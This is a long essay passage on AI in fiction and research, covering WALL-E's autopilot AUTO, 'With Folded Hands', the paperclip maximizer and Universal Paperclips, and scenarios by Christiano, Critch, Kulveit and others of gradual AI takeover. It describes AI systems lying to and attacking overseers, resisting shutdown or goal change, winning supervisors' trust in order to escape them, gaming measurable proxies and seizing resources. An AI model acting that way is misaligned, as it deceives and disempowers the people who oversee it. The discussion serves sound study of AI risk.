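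AUTO also behaves like a villain. It lies about the plant, gives WALL-E a severe electric shock, throws him and EVE down a garbage chute, and locks the captain in his quarters. Later it crushes WALL-E with the holo-detector. Pixar describes AUTO as determined to carry out its secret orders "at any cost", regardless of what happens to the people on board.

AUTO's motives are much less villainous. Shmoop asks whether AUTO is evil or just following its job description, and *Human crisis* blames only the people who gave the order. AUTO shows no hatred and no interest in ruling for its own sake. While it controls the ship, it keeps the passengers comfortable and lets the captain make the morning announcements. It uses force only when someone threatens to take the ship to Earth, as instrumental convergence would predict.

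AUTO is loyal to the order itself, even though Forthright's stated reason for it was that people couldn't live on Earth. AUTO does tell the captain, "On the Axiom, you will survive," which sounds like concern for people, and the captain replies that he wants to live. But if AUTO were trying to protect the passengers, a plant growing on Earth would be important evidence about where they could survive. AUTO could have argued that one seedling from inside a refrigerator is weak evidence, and that EVE's recordings show a wasteland. Instead, it calls the plant irrelevant.

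Forthright is responsible for the goal, but AUTO chooses the means. The quoted parts of the message contain no order to lie or to attack anyone. A human officer who did these things could not use the directive as an excuse, because he could have refused it, but it isn't clear that AUTO could. The review *WALL-E (2008, Directed by Andrew Stanton)* says that AUTO, unlike WALL-E, lacks the imagination to go beyond its programming. If so, AUTO is the plot's villain but is more like Bradbury's fire pumps than a tyrant.

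M-O, one of the ship's cleaning robots, makes the same kind of obedience funny. He scans WALL-E, finds him filthy and leaves his assigned path to scrub WALL-E's tracks. Other robots crash behind him, but M-O keeps cleaning. His obsession eventually leads him to the garbage airlock, where he accidentally jams the door and saves WALL-E and EVE from being blown into space. At this stage M-O is no more flexible than AUTO, but he does less harm because he controls only a brush rather than the whole ship.

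Stanton has said he chose everything in the film to support one premise, that "irrational love defeats life's programming". WALL-E and EVE both abandon their directives for each other, so the story needs a robot that won't abandon its own. AUTO fills that role, but it wasn't always the main opponent. In an early version, WALL-E led a robot revolt against cruel, boneless green creatures who turned out to be descended from humans.

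### Passengers who never have to stand

In the finished film, the descendants are friendly but almost helpless. They lie in hover chairs that follow lines on the floor, drink their meals from cups and talk to one another through screens, even when side by side. The ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, and they press a button to change the color of their clothes.

A passenger called John reaches too far with an empty cup, falls out of his chair and can't get up. Two steward robots redirect the traffic around him and tell him to stay where he is until a service robot comes. They keep him safe but don't help him learn to stand. Machines on the Axiom do tasks so reliably that people stop practicing them, lose the skills and then need the machines. Low gravity has also weakened their bones. In his first message, Forthright recommends a few laps around the jogging track, and the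 captain is surprised to learn that the ship has one.

The captain has lost most of his job in the same way. He asks the computer for a status report and hears that everything is unchanged. When he finds that he has slept until 12:30, he turns the artificial sun back to sunrise so he can still make the morning announcements. He reads the cover of the operations manual as "Operate Manuel" and waits for Manuel to speak, until AUTO opens the book for him. Stanton wanted him to seem unchallenged rather than stupid, and the captain learns quickly once he becomes curious about Earth.

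The passengers also depend on the ship for information. According to an essay in Confluence, hosted by New York University, they get all their news and entertainment from one medium and have lost touch with reality. Mary, another passenger, learns that the ship has a swimming pool only after WALL-E accidentally breaks her screen. Passengers who notice so little of their surroundings are unlikely to ask why a five-year cruise has lasted seven centuries.

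Nothing in the film suggests that AUTO or the service robots set out to weaken anyone. The chairs, drinks and screens each give passengers what they want, but together they weaken everyone aboard. This makes A113 much easier for AUTO to enforce, because the captain has never given a difficult order and the passengers can barely walk.

### Care without a limit

In "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), Jack Williamson had imagined robots that deliberately keep people helpless. He wrote it after the Second World War and the atomic bombings of Japan, worried that well-intentioned inventions might end in disaster.

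In the story, Underhill, who sells robots, loses his business to the humanoids, sleek black machines that offer their services free. Their directive is to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They take over the town's jobs, then forbid anything that might cause an injury. When people remain unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. His earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built the humanoids to protect people and made it impossible for anyone to interfere with them. He and Underhill try to destroy the central machine that controls the humanoids, but fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes up happy and remembers nothing about inventing them. Underhill sits with folded hands because he isn't allowed to do anything.

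"Serve and obey" and "guard from harm" conflict whenever a person wants to do something risky, and the humanoids put protection first. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in 1942, use the same ranking. His robots must not injure people or allow them to come to harm through inaction, and they obey orders only when this rule permits. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a machine that applied the rule without limit could forbid almost everything.

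A113 is much narrower than the directive Williamson's humanoids follow. It keeps the passengers away from Earth but doesn't prevent them from walking, reading or swimming. The humanoids would not have let John and Mary into the pool, whereas the ship's lifeguard robot tells them not to splash and breaks down when John splashes it.

Evidence would also be less useful against the humanoids than against AUTO. The captain can show that conditions on Earth have changed, even if AUTO ignores him, but Underhill could never prove that life had become free of danger. The humanoids' task will last as long as there are people to protect. Finding the person who gave the order would not help either, because Sledge is alive and wants them to stop. He had tried to protect his robots from people who would misuse them, and this left him unable to control them too.

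### The manual switch

AUTO's builders included a manual setting that lets people take over. The captain tricks AUTO with an image of the plant and gets out of his quarters. He and AUTO struggle over the controls while WALL-E holds the holo-detector open. The captain then stands up, switches AUTO to manual and tells it, "you are relieved of duty!" (Everyday Power, *25 WALL-E Quotes From the Lovable Robot Movie*). EVE puts the plant in the detector, and the ship goes home.

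The switch is a convenient solution. AUTO is careful enough to hide a plant in an escape pod set to destroy itself, yet in almost 700 years it hasn't disabled the switch that can defeat it. Perhaps no earlier captain had known about A113 or tried to take the wheel, but a machine that planned ahead would have expected that one might. By leaving the switch working, AUTO happens to behave as theorists of the shutdown problem would want, but it resists when someone tries to use it.

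The switch still fits the rest of the story, because the captain has to learn what Earth is, discover that the autopilot is following a secret order and get out of his chair before he can use it. The switch works even though he never persuades AUTO that the order has lapsed or that he has the authority to cancel it.

One criticism of *WALL-E* (2008, directed by Andrew Stanton) is that it concentrates on the romance and backs away from its political implications. The ending supports this criticism, because defeating AUTO resolves the plot without anyone asking how one company came to decide whether humanity could go home. Stanton has said he didn't set out to make a film about consumerism, but needed a reason for one robot to be left cleaning the Earth.

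Switching off the autopilot doesn't settle whether the captain was right to return to Earth. Stanton felt that half the audience at one test screening believed the passengers would be unable to cope there and would die out. Pixar added an animated sequence to the closing credits in which people and robots restore the planet together.

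## The paperclip maximizer and the game made from it

The *paperclip maximizer* is a thought experiment about a powerful AI that rigidly pursues the senseless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It wipes out humanity because it can use the Earth for paperclips. AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, follows an order just as rigidly, though that order once made sense. The factories in Dick's "Autofac" are a forerunner of the paperclip maximizer, but they make goods that people need.

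### Two versions of the idea

The best-known source of the paperclip maximizer is Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and warns readers not to assume that one would have human motives. A superintelligence might serve people with no wish to rebel, or it might care only about something arbitrary, such as paperclips. Later, the paper describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

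The paperclip example takes up only a few lines of Bostrom's paper. He concludes that people should build a superintelligence as soon as they can do so with great care, partly because it could protect them from the military or terrorist use of advanced nanotechnology.

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, attributes the first mention of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list for futurists known as extropians. Earlier versions of the page credited Bostrom's paper or conversations between the two men around 2003.

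In the usual story, people give the machine the wrong goal, which researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of *inner alignment*, in which people give the machine one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. In a roughly similar way, evolution favored ancestors who left many descendants, but people want food, sex and company for their own sake, and many use contraception. The page now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after a molecular shape that nobody would think to ask for.

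The two versions need different remedies. Programmers who asked for paperclips could have asked for something better, but in Yudkowsky's version even a well-chosen request might produce a machine whose goal is to make squiggles.

### From paperclips to the end of the world

The argument begins with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Under the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent machine could have this goal, which has no stopping point. Adding a limit might not be enough. Suppose the machine has to make a million paperclips, and its only goal is to maximize the probability that it has succeeded. After one count, it puts that probability at 99.9 percent. A second count would raise it to 99.99 percent, and better sensors would raise it further, so the machine always has some use for more metal and electricity. A penalty for each extra check would solve this, but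 the programmers would have to think of it in advance.

Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to plan better than people and to invent powerful technologies, so it might have no rivals. Even if its makers confined it to one computer and let it communicate only by text, it might talk someone into releasing it. In the Alignment Forum's version, the machine may start with roughly human intelligence and earn money to buy paperclips. It then improves its own intelligence, because a smarter machine will end up with more paperclips.

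The third step is resource capture. The 2003 paper moves quickly from the goal to the conversion of the Earth. Bostrom did not set out the general principle, instrumental convergence, until 2012. The Alignment Forum page makes the point with a well-known line about an AI that neither hates nor loves people: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

Finally, the machine resists any attempt to change its goal. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if people leave it alone, and a thousand if they reprogram it to make staples. After the change, its goal would be to make staples. But it has to decide before the change, when its only goal is still to make paperclips, so it resists.

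Bostrom presents this reasoning as good news, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would want to stay friendly, just as a true friend wants to remain your friend. He adds that the argument need not apply to people, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. It does apply to a machine with one clearly identified top goal, which is how he recommends building a superintelligence. Such a machine would also preserve a goal that its programmers had specified by mistake.

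### Playing the machine

Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, turned the thought experiment into *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game released on October 9, 2017. He wanted to learn the programming language JavaScript, and he liked "clicker games", in which players press a button to make a number go up and then buy things that make it go up faster. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, the genre began largely as parody. When Lantz suggested how to make one such parody, *Cow Clicker*, more fun, its designer replied, "no, that's the point, Frank." About two million people played *Universal Paperclips*.

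The game opens with a count of zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click uses an inch of wire. The player sells the clips, adjusts the price, and buys more wire and machines that make clips automatically. After 2,000 clips, a message about "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification" appears, which is the first clear sign that the player is an AI with human supervisors. They allow it more processors and memory as they come to trust it.

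The player earns trust by reaching production targets, writing a limerick and solving mathematical problems. Later achievements earn more, and the player wiki on Fandom lists 10 points for curing cancer, 12 for world peace, 15 for solving global warming and 20 for curing male baldness. The player can also give the supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so ten gifts cost $511.5 million. At 100 points, the player can release the HypnoDrones, advertising drones that somehow end all human resistance.

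Trust is the supervisors' only safeguard, and it is a poor measure of safety. They reward the machine for being useful, and a machine whose only goal is making paperclips has reason to be useful until it no longer needs them. The cancer cure is real, so checking it would not reveal why the machine developed it. One project is called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", after Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In the game, the project unlocks the cures and earns one point of trust, so the machine benefits from studying human values without adopting them.

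In the second stage, the player converts the Earth into clips. Drones collect matter and turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and this equipment costs clips instead of dollars. A screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows 5.9 octillion grams of matter still available, roughly the mass of the Earth, and drones collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate, collecting it all would take about 39,000 years. But the next upgrade, at 5,000 drones, makes them 1,000 times as effective, which cuts the time to 39 years, and further upgrades shorten it more.

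In the third stage, the machine sends self-replicating probes into space. Having won its supervisors' trust in order to get rid of them, it now has to decide how far to trust its own copies. The player divides a limited amount of trust among the probes' abilities, such as speed, copying and protection from hazards. More trust makes the probes more capable but also increases the risk of "value drift", in which some stop caring about paperclips and become Drifters. Fighting begins once there are a million Drifters. Another screen in the same article shows 2,385 probes launched and 77.6 octillion descendants, of which 5.9 octillion, or about one in thirteen, have drifted.

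When the player has used up all the matter in the universe, the defeated Emperor of Drift sends a message telling the machine that it has "No Matter, No Reason, No Purpose" and offering it exile in a new universe. A player who accepts starts again with a small advantage. A player who refuses eliminates value drift and takes the machine apart for clips, starting with the probes, drones and factories and ending with the processors and memory. According to *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019), the player then makes the last clips by pressing the original button. The final count is 30 septendecillion, or 3 followed by 55 zeros.

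The second ending shows that the machine values its survival only as a means of making paperclips. Once no other material is left, its parts are worth more as paperclips than as machinery. Grey goo would also stop when it ran out of matter, but it wouldn't dismantle itself.

### What the player doesn't see

In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky says that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. A reader of Bostrom's paper can accept that a machine might ignore people and still find it hard to imagine how. The game lets the player experience this, mainly through what it leaves off the screen. Schmalzer points out that the display contains only what matters for making paperclips. The public appears as a demand percentage, which disappears after the HypnoDrones. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's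 *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* pushed demand to 886 percent and could not tell what this meant for the world.

Players can end the human race in this game without being cruel. They want the next upgrade, and nothing on the screen reminds them of the people it will affect. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* describes curing cancer and bringing about world peace as boxes to check on the way to more clips. Some players become attached to the task. A writer for Vice recalls a friend who messaged "Hold my hand?" as the last of the universe ran out.

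Lantz also wanted players to notice their own compulsion. They are intelligent and know that the paperclips are worthless, yet they stay up late making more. In an interview that Schmalzer quotes, he says this shows them "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". It's a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligent beings can't care about pointless things. But Lantz also says that people make the number go up because it's fun. The count is their means to enjoyment, and they stop when they get bored or hungry. Bostrom's machine has no other goal, so even an obsessed player has only a rough idea of its position.

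The game shows what a paperclip maximizer might do after winning, but it is less informative about how a machine could gain so much power. The HypnoDrones succeed every time, and the game never shows how they work.

### Companies as slow AI

*Universal Paperclips* begins as a game about running a business, with slogans, a hostile takeover and a monopoly. Stock trading soon earns money much faster than selling clips. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay on the game, calls Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation". It argues that he criticizes companies and governments for racing to build AI but doesn't examine the economic system behind the race.

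Two science fiction writers made similar arguments that December. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to pick more. Ted Chiang replies that corporations are already machines that pursue one goal without remorse or insight. He thinks technology billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves, and so have created "a devil in their own image". In a passage that Boucher quotes, Chiang calls for "the machines to wake up", by which he means companies.

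In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross called companies "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing (2017), he argued that companies show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth ahead of any moral consideration. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reports that Stross proposes using the history of companies as a template for what to expect from AI. This use of the comparison is more modest than Chiang's, because a person can accept it and still worry about AI.

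The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts much of the comparison. Facebook's employees know that people value offline friendships, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence might be in the same position. But Alexander objects to treating the likeness as evidence against the danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, yet nobody concludes from this that fusion plants will never exist. He also points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up, so the psychology of billionaires can't explain its origin.

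Alexander is right that the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it's justified. But some of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's purpose. One commented that Chiang was really arguing about capitalism, and that his essay gives no reason to think AI is safe unless capitalism is safe too, which Chiang believes it isn't. Another noted that companies seeking profit are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so people who worry about either capitalism or AI have reason to worry about both.

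Bostrom had already distinguished companies from superintelligences in 2003. He writes that a corporation can do things that no individual can, but it isn't integrated enough to count as a single intellect, and in many fields it does worse than one person. Unlike the maximizer, a company also needs staff to run it and customers to pay it. Norbert Wiener's bottle manufacturer went bankrupt when he had made too many bottles to sell. In the game, this dependence on people ends when the HypnoDrones are released. Losing all its customers would ruin a business, but the paperclip machine gets their resources and speeds up.

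The corporate reading therefore fits the first stage of the game best. It can still explain part of the later stages if the subject is accumulation in general, because profit, like paperclips, is a target for which no amount is enough. It doesn't explain the final stage, in which the machine destroys itself to make more paperclips. The comparison remains popular. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, applies it to AI and education and says Stross's version made him rethink the subject.

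### Objections to the machine itself

Rhizome also doubts that such a capable AI would fail to understand what its creators meant. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a failure. The machine in the game understands people well enough to cure their diseases and manipulate them, but it has no goal that would make their intentions matter. The objection would work against a machine whose goal was to do what its makers intended, because understanding them better would improve its behavior. The thought experiment raises the problem of whether anyone can reliably give a machine that goal.

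The essay also suggests that an advanced AI would keep people alive as a resource. But a paperclip maximizer would keep them only while they helped it make more clips than it could get from their atoms and land.

A commenter on Slate Star Codex quotes a different complaint from Chiang, that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems nobody can follow. Another commenter answers that if it could take any of a billion forms, there is little reason to assume most are safe. Even the mathematician might want more computers. Chiang later questioned how the machine would become so powerful. Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that he finds an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better programs, less plausible the more closely he examines its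 assumptions. If he is right, a machine with a foolish goal might remain weak enough for people to correct.

The doubts that Tarsney and Thorstad raised about instrumental convergence in 2025 and 2026 apply more strongly to the third step, from an arbitrary goal to seizing resources. Thorstad's point about agents with many goals doesn't apply to a machine that by definition has only one, but it does give reason to doubt that other machines would behave the same way. Tarsney finds the claim of instrumental convergence most useful for agents close to absolute power, and Bostrom's machine is such an agent only because Bostrom assumes it has no rivals.

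The Alignment Forum page has also become more cautious. An older version says that any future AI with general intelligence must have something close to human values "if it is not to destroy us". A later edit limits this claim to an AI with full power over everything it could ever reach, and changes the danger from the destruction of humanity to the loss of most of the future's potential, as people would judge it. The older version also says that human values don't emerge by themselves when a process optimizes for something else, while the later one says only that they seem unlikely to.

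## Researchers' scenarios of economies that produce for no one

The paperclip maximizer is one machine with one goal and no rivals. Writers on AI have also described futures in which companies hand their work to AI, one profitable decision at a time, until the economy does little or nothing for people. No machine seizes control in these futures, and much of the harm comes from many firms doing their ordinary business. The writers intend these scenarios as warnings about real technology, but the plots resemble those of Pohl and Dick.

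### Two companies without customers

Scott Alexander, who defended the paperclip argument against Ted Chiang, had already written one such scenario, *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex in 2016. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company's inventor believes in progress, its workers need wages, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice.

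In one scenario, a battery company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. Then a fund run by algorithms buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy would still build mines, roads and factories and show all the usual signs of growth, but no person would want anything from it.

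Alexander's simplest version has only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot contains ten tons of steel and mines twelve tons before it wears out. A hundred robots then bring in enough steel for 120 replacements, and after ten rounds there are 619 robots. If each robot mined only nine tons, there would be 35. The loop can grow without consumers as long as each robot mines more steel than it contains, but it would stop growing if people took two tons out of every twelve.

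Alexander then argues against his own loop. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people. Nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop, so one would have to form by accident. He mentions an accidental result of automation, in which two bidding algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. A long chain of suppliers could also drift from what people want. He imagines a hundred layers between a raw-materials company and the people at the end of the chain, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants. If each layer delivered 98 percent of what the next one wanted, an invented figure, the whole chain would deliver only about 13 percent of what people wanted.

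Alexander didn't expect this future because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

Nick Bostrom had described an even emptier society in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is full of technical marvels but has no conscious inhabitants, and he compares it to a Disneyland without children. People may still be alive in Alexander's economy but have no influence on what it makes, whereas Bostrom's society has nobody who could benefit. His description would no longer apply if the machines could enjoy their products, as the Ration Board's robots may enjoy their hats.

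### Getting what people can measure

Alexander's hundred layers drift without anyone noticing. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (March 2019), which is about proxy objectives, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests how an economy could drift while people were checking it.

Trial and error works well for targets that people can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether he chose well. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so it widens the gap in performance between these two kinds of task.

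In Christiano's scenario, a police force that aims to reduce complaints may begin by preventing crime, but it can also hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. Companies that aim for profit can manipulate their customers. Investors who try to use their profits to improve the world end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

For a while, people notice such problems and fix them with better measures and new restrictions. As the system becomes more complex, they need AI for the repairs too, and this AI also pursues something easy to measure. Norbert Wiener's bottle manufacturer discovered his problem when he went bankrupt, but in Christiano's scenario looking prosperous is one of the targets, so people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind the others economically and militarily.

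In the discussion below the post, Christiano says that he expects people to avoid catastrophe in the median case, and that the slow stage could be short. If technology has transformed the solar system by 2050, he writes, it's not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. Carl Shulman replies that the slow stage is unstable. He argues that people whose AI does roughly what they want will use it to improve the next systems and undo the manipulation, and that if they have lost the power to do so, they will soon lose everything else.

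Christiano also explains why the robots in this half of the scenario don't kill anyone. Developers can probably train an AI to avoid actions that would look bad on video, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. In the more violent second half of the post, AI systems seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating when people can no longer recover.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained why people couldn't take back control later. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees. By then, they would be almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, they wouldn't want the change reversed, and together they could prevent it. Dick's O'Neill could set one factory against another, but people in Christiano's scenario have no such option.

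### The production web

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which credits Alexander with the idea of an ascended economy. Critch's main scenario, the "production web", begins with an algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow and communications to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.

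The most automated firms make deals fastest, and those in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin trading with one another. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together, these firms need no supplies from anyone else. One of them develops software that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years most of the human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

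At first, people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The firms switch to digital currencies when banks become too slow for them, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Antitrust law offers little help, since its standard is whether consumers benefit. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them.

The firms serve their customers very well for years. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms no longer need to appease anyone, and they capture resources on the scale of grey goo, depleting or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't live.

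Critch retells the scenario with the details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so the strict ones relax their rules or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments decline because they find that they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

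The order of events makes no difference because competition pushes every version in the same direction. Suppose ten firms each supply a tenth of a market, and one switches off its software. Its costs rise, its customers leave, and it goes out of business. The other nine now supply a ninth each, so the market gets as many goods as before. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay away.

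Competition is a better explanation for the firms' automation than for Critch's ending. If each firm's software did what its shareholders wanted, the firms would compete just as hard, but the profits would go to people, who could spend them on food and clean water. Critch's ending also assumes that the firms don't pursue their owners' interests. In his story, their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned early on to produce good business results. This is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer, in which training produces a goal that nobody asked for.

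Critch therefore thinks the world needs both to give each AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside and to reduce the competitive pressure. He says researchers would still have to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues in January 2025, extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions lose one of their main reasons to look after people, and people lose their main way of putting pressure on them.

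If wages provide 70 percent of a government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce would cut revenue by 35 percent, which no government could ignore for long. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wages provide only 4 percent, the same strike would cut revenue by 2 percent, and the strikers would have much less power even though their case was just as good.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how Kulveit and his colleagues apply this to different parts of society. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, it produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, without democratic participation. These changes reinforce one another until people can't reverse them. They conclude that making each AI system obey its designers would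 not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

The machines aboard the Axiom in *WALL-E* look after passengers who contribute nothing, because their makers built them to. A government has no such directive, or at least none that it can't change. Institutions now serve people partly because they need them, but governments also pay for the care of people who will never work again, because voters want them to and because officials have parents of their own to think of. Much of the argument depends on how long such motives would last in a government that could manage without voters.

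### Robots that build robots

None of these scenarios estimates how quickly an economy without workers could grow, but *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) does. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought wrote it and call it a rough research note. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. A whole array of factories would copy itself together, each making parts for the others' machines, and no single robot would copy itself.

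The explosion has three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by monitoring them and giving them instructions through phones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as workers improve, firms are run better and office workers move to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom, like K. Eric Drexler's hypothetical assemblers.

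The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double once they did all the work. They first compare the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio is about one to two, so the factories would need about two years to reproduce themselves. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

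Their second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but cheaper AI labor lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar also give a looser estimate of a few years.

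They expect doublings to get faster with experience, and use animal reproduction to guess at the fastest possible rate. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed as much power as a human body, the planet could run 100 trillion of them. That is about 12,000 for every person alive, compared with nine in Morey Fry's household in "The Midas Plague". In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings.

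*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar starting rate from better data. Its author, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applies a method that John von Neumann, who also designed the self-replicating machine, developed to calculate the fastest rate at which a whole economy can expand. Binder finds that an economy run by robots could double its physical output about once a year, even with no new technology. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years.

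The first doublings would be slower, because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder doesn't expect mineral shortages to stop the process, though cheap oil would run out. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers.

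An economy growing at Binder's maximum rate produces machinery, materials and energy rather than consumer goods, like Alexander's steel loop on a larger scale. People could consume some of the output, but growth would slow. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The table compares two countries that each start with 100 units of output. It assumes that both grow steadily and that the first reinvests everything and doubles every year.

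| Year | First country's output | Second country's output | Goods for people in the second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 6,400 | 3,200 |

After ten years, people in the second country receive 64 times as much as at the start, while people in the first still receive nothing. But the first country can build 16 times as many weapons as the second. The second may reinvest more to protect itself, leaving less for its people. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview, Binder discusses why competition makes restraint in reinvestment unstable.

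Binder's tables don't show that any of this will happen. He assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and says that current systems are not close to it. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the analysis but thought it revealed very little about how likely an industrial explosion is. Still, the calculation weakens one objection to Alexander's loop, that an economy would stop without people to buy its products. Such an economy could keep growing as long as whoever controlled it kept reinvesting.

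### Owners, customers and voters

People might not need to work if they owned the machines. Many retired people already live on savings, and governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Small shares might be enough. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a person whose share of it fell by 99 percent would still be ten times richer.

The reply is that shares depend on the law for protection, and a government that no longer needs shareholders could change the law. An ordinary fund might also not own shares in the companies that end up mattering. Even an owner whose shares are secure could have trouble buying land or clean water, because robots can't easily make more of the Earth's surface. Becoming ten times richer does little to help someone buy these goods if other buyers have become a thousand times richer.

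The first reader to comment on Alexander's post argued that consumers are harder to replace than workers or managers. Even if AI made most people obsolete, a few million extremely wealthy owners would remain, and they would want things. This is a good objection to the idea of an economy with no purpose at all, but the economy could still serve those owners and no one else. A ruler who reinvested everything in weapons would also be a consumer of a kind.

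Binder thinks rulers are the main political danger. Governments with oil wells can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position. He doesn't consider this inevitable. Bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which he thinks full automation could supply within a decade or so.

Law could in principle keep the machines under control. Binder expects regulation to slow them but doubts that it could stop them, because whichever state or country allowed the robots would collect the profits. On a smaller scale, Alexander suggested that someone could write an automated ride-sharing app that paid a bounty to anyone who lent it computing power. The app would keep running even if the government arrested the programmer.

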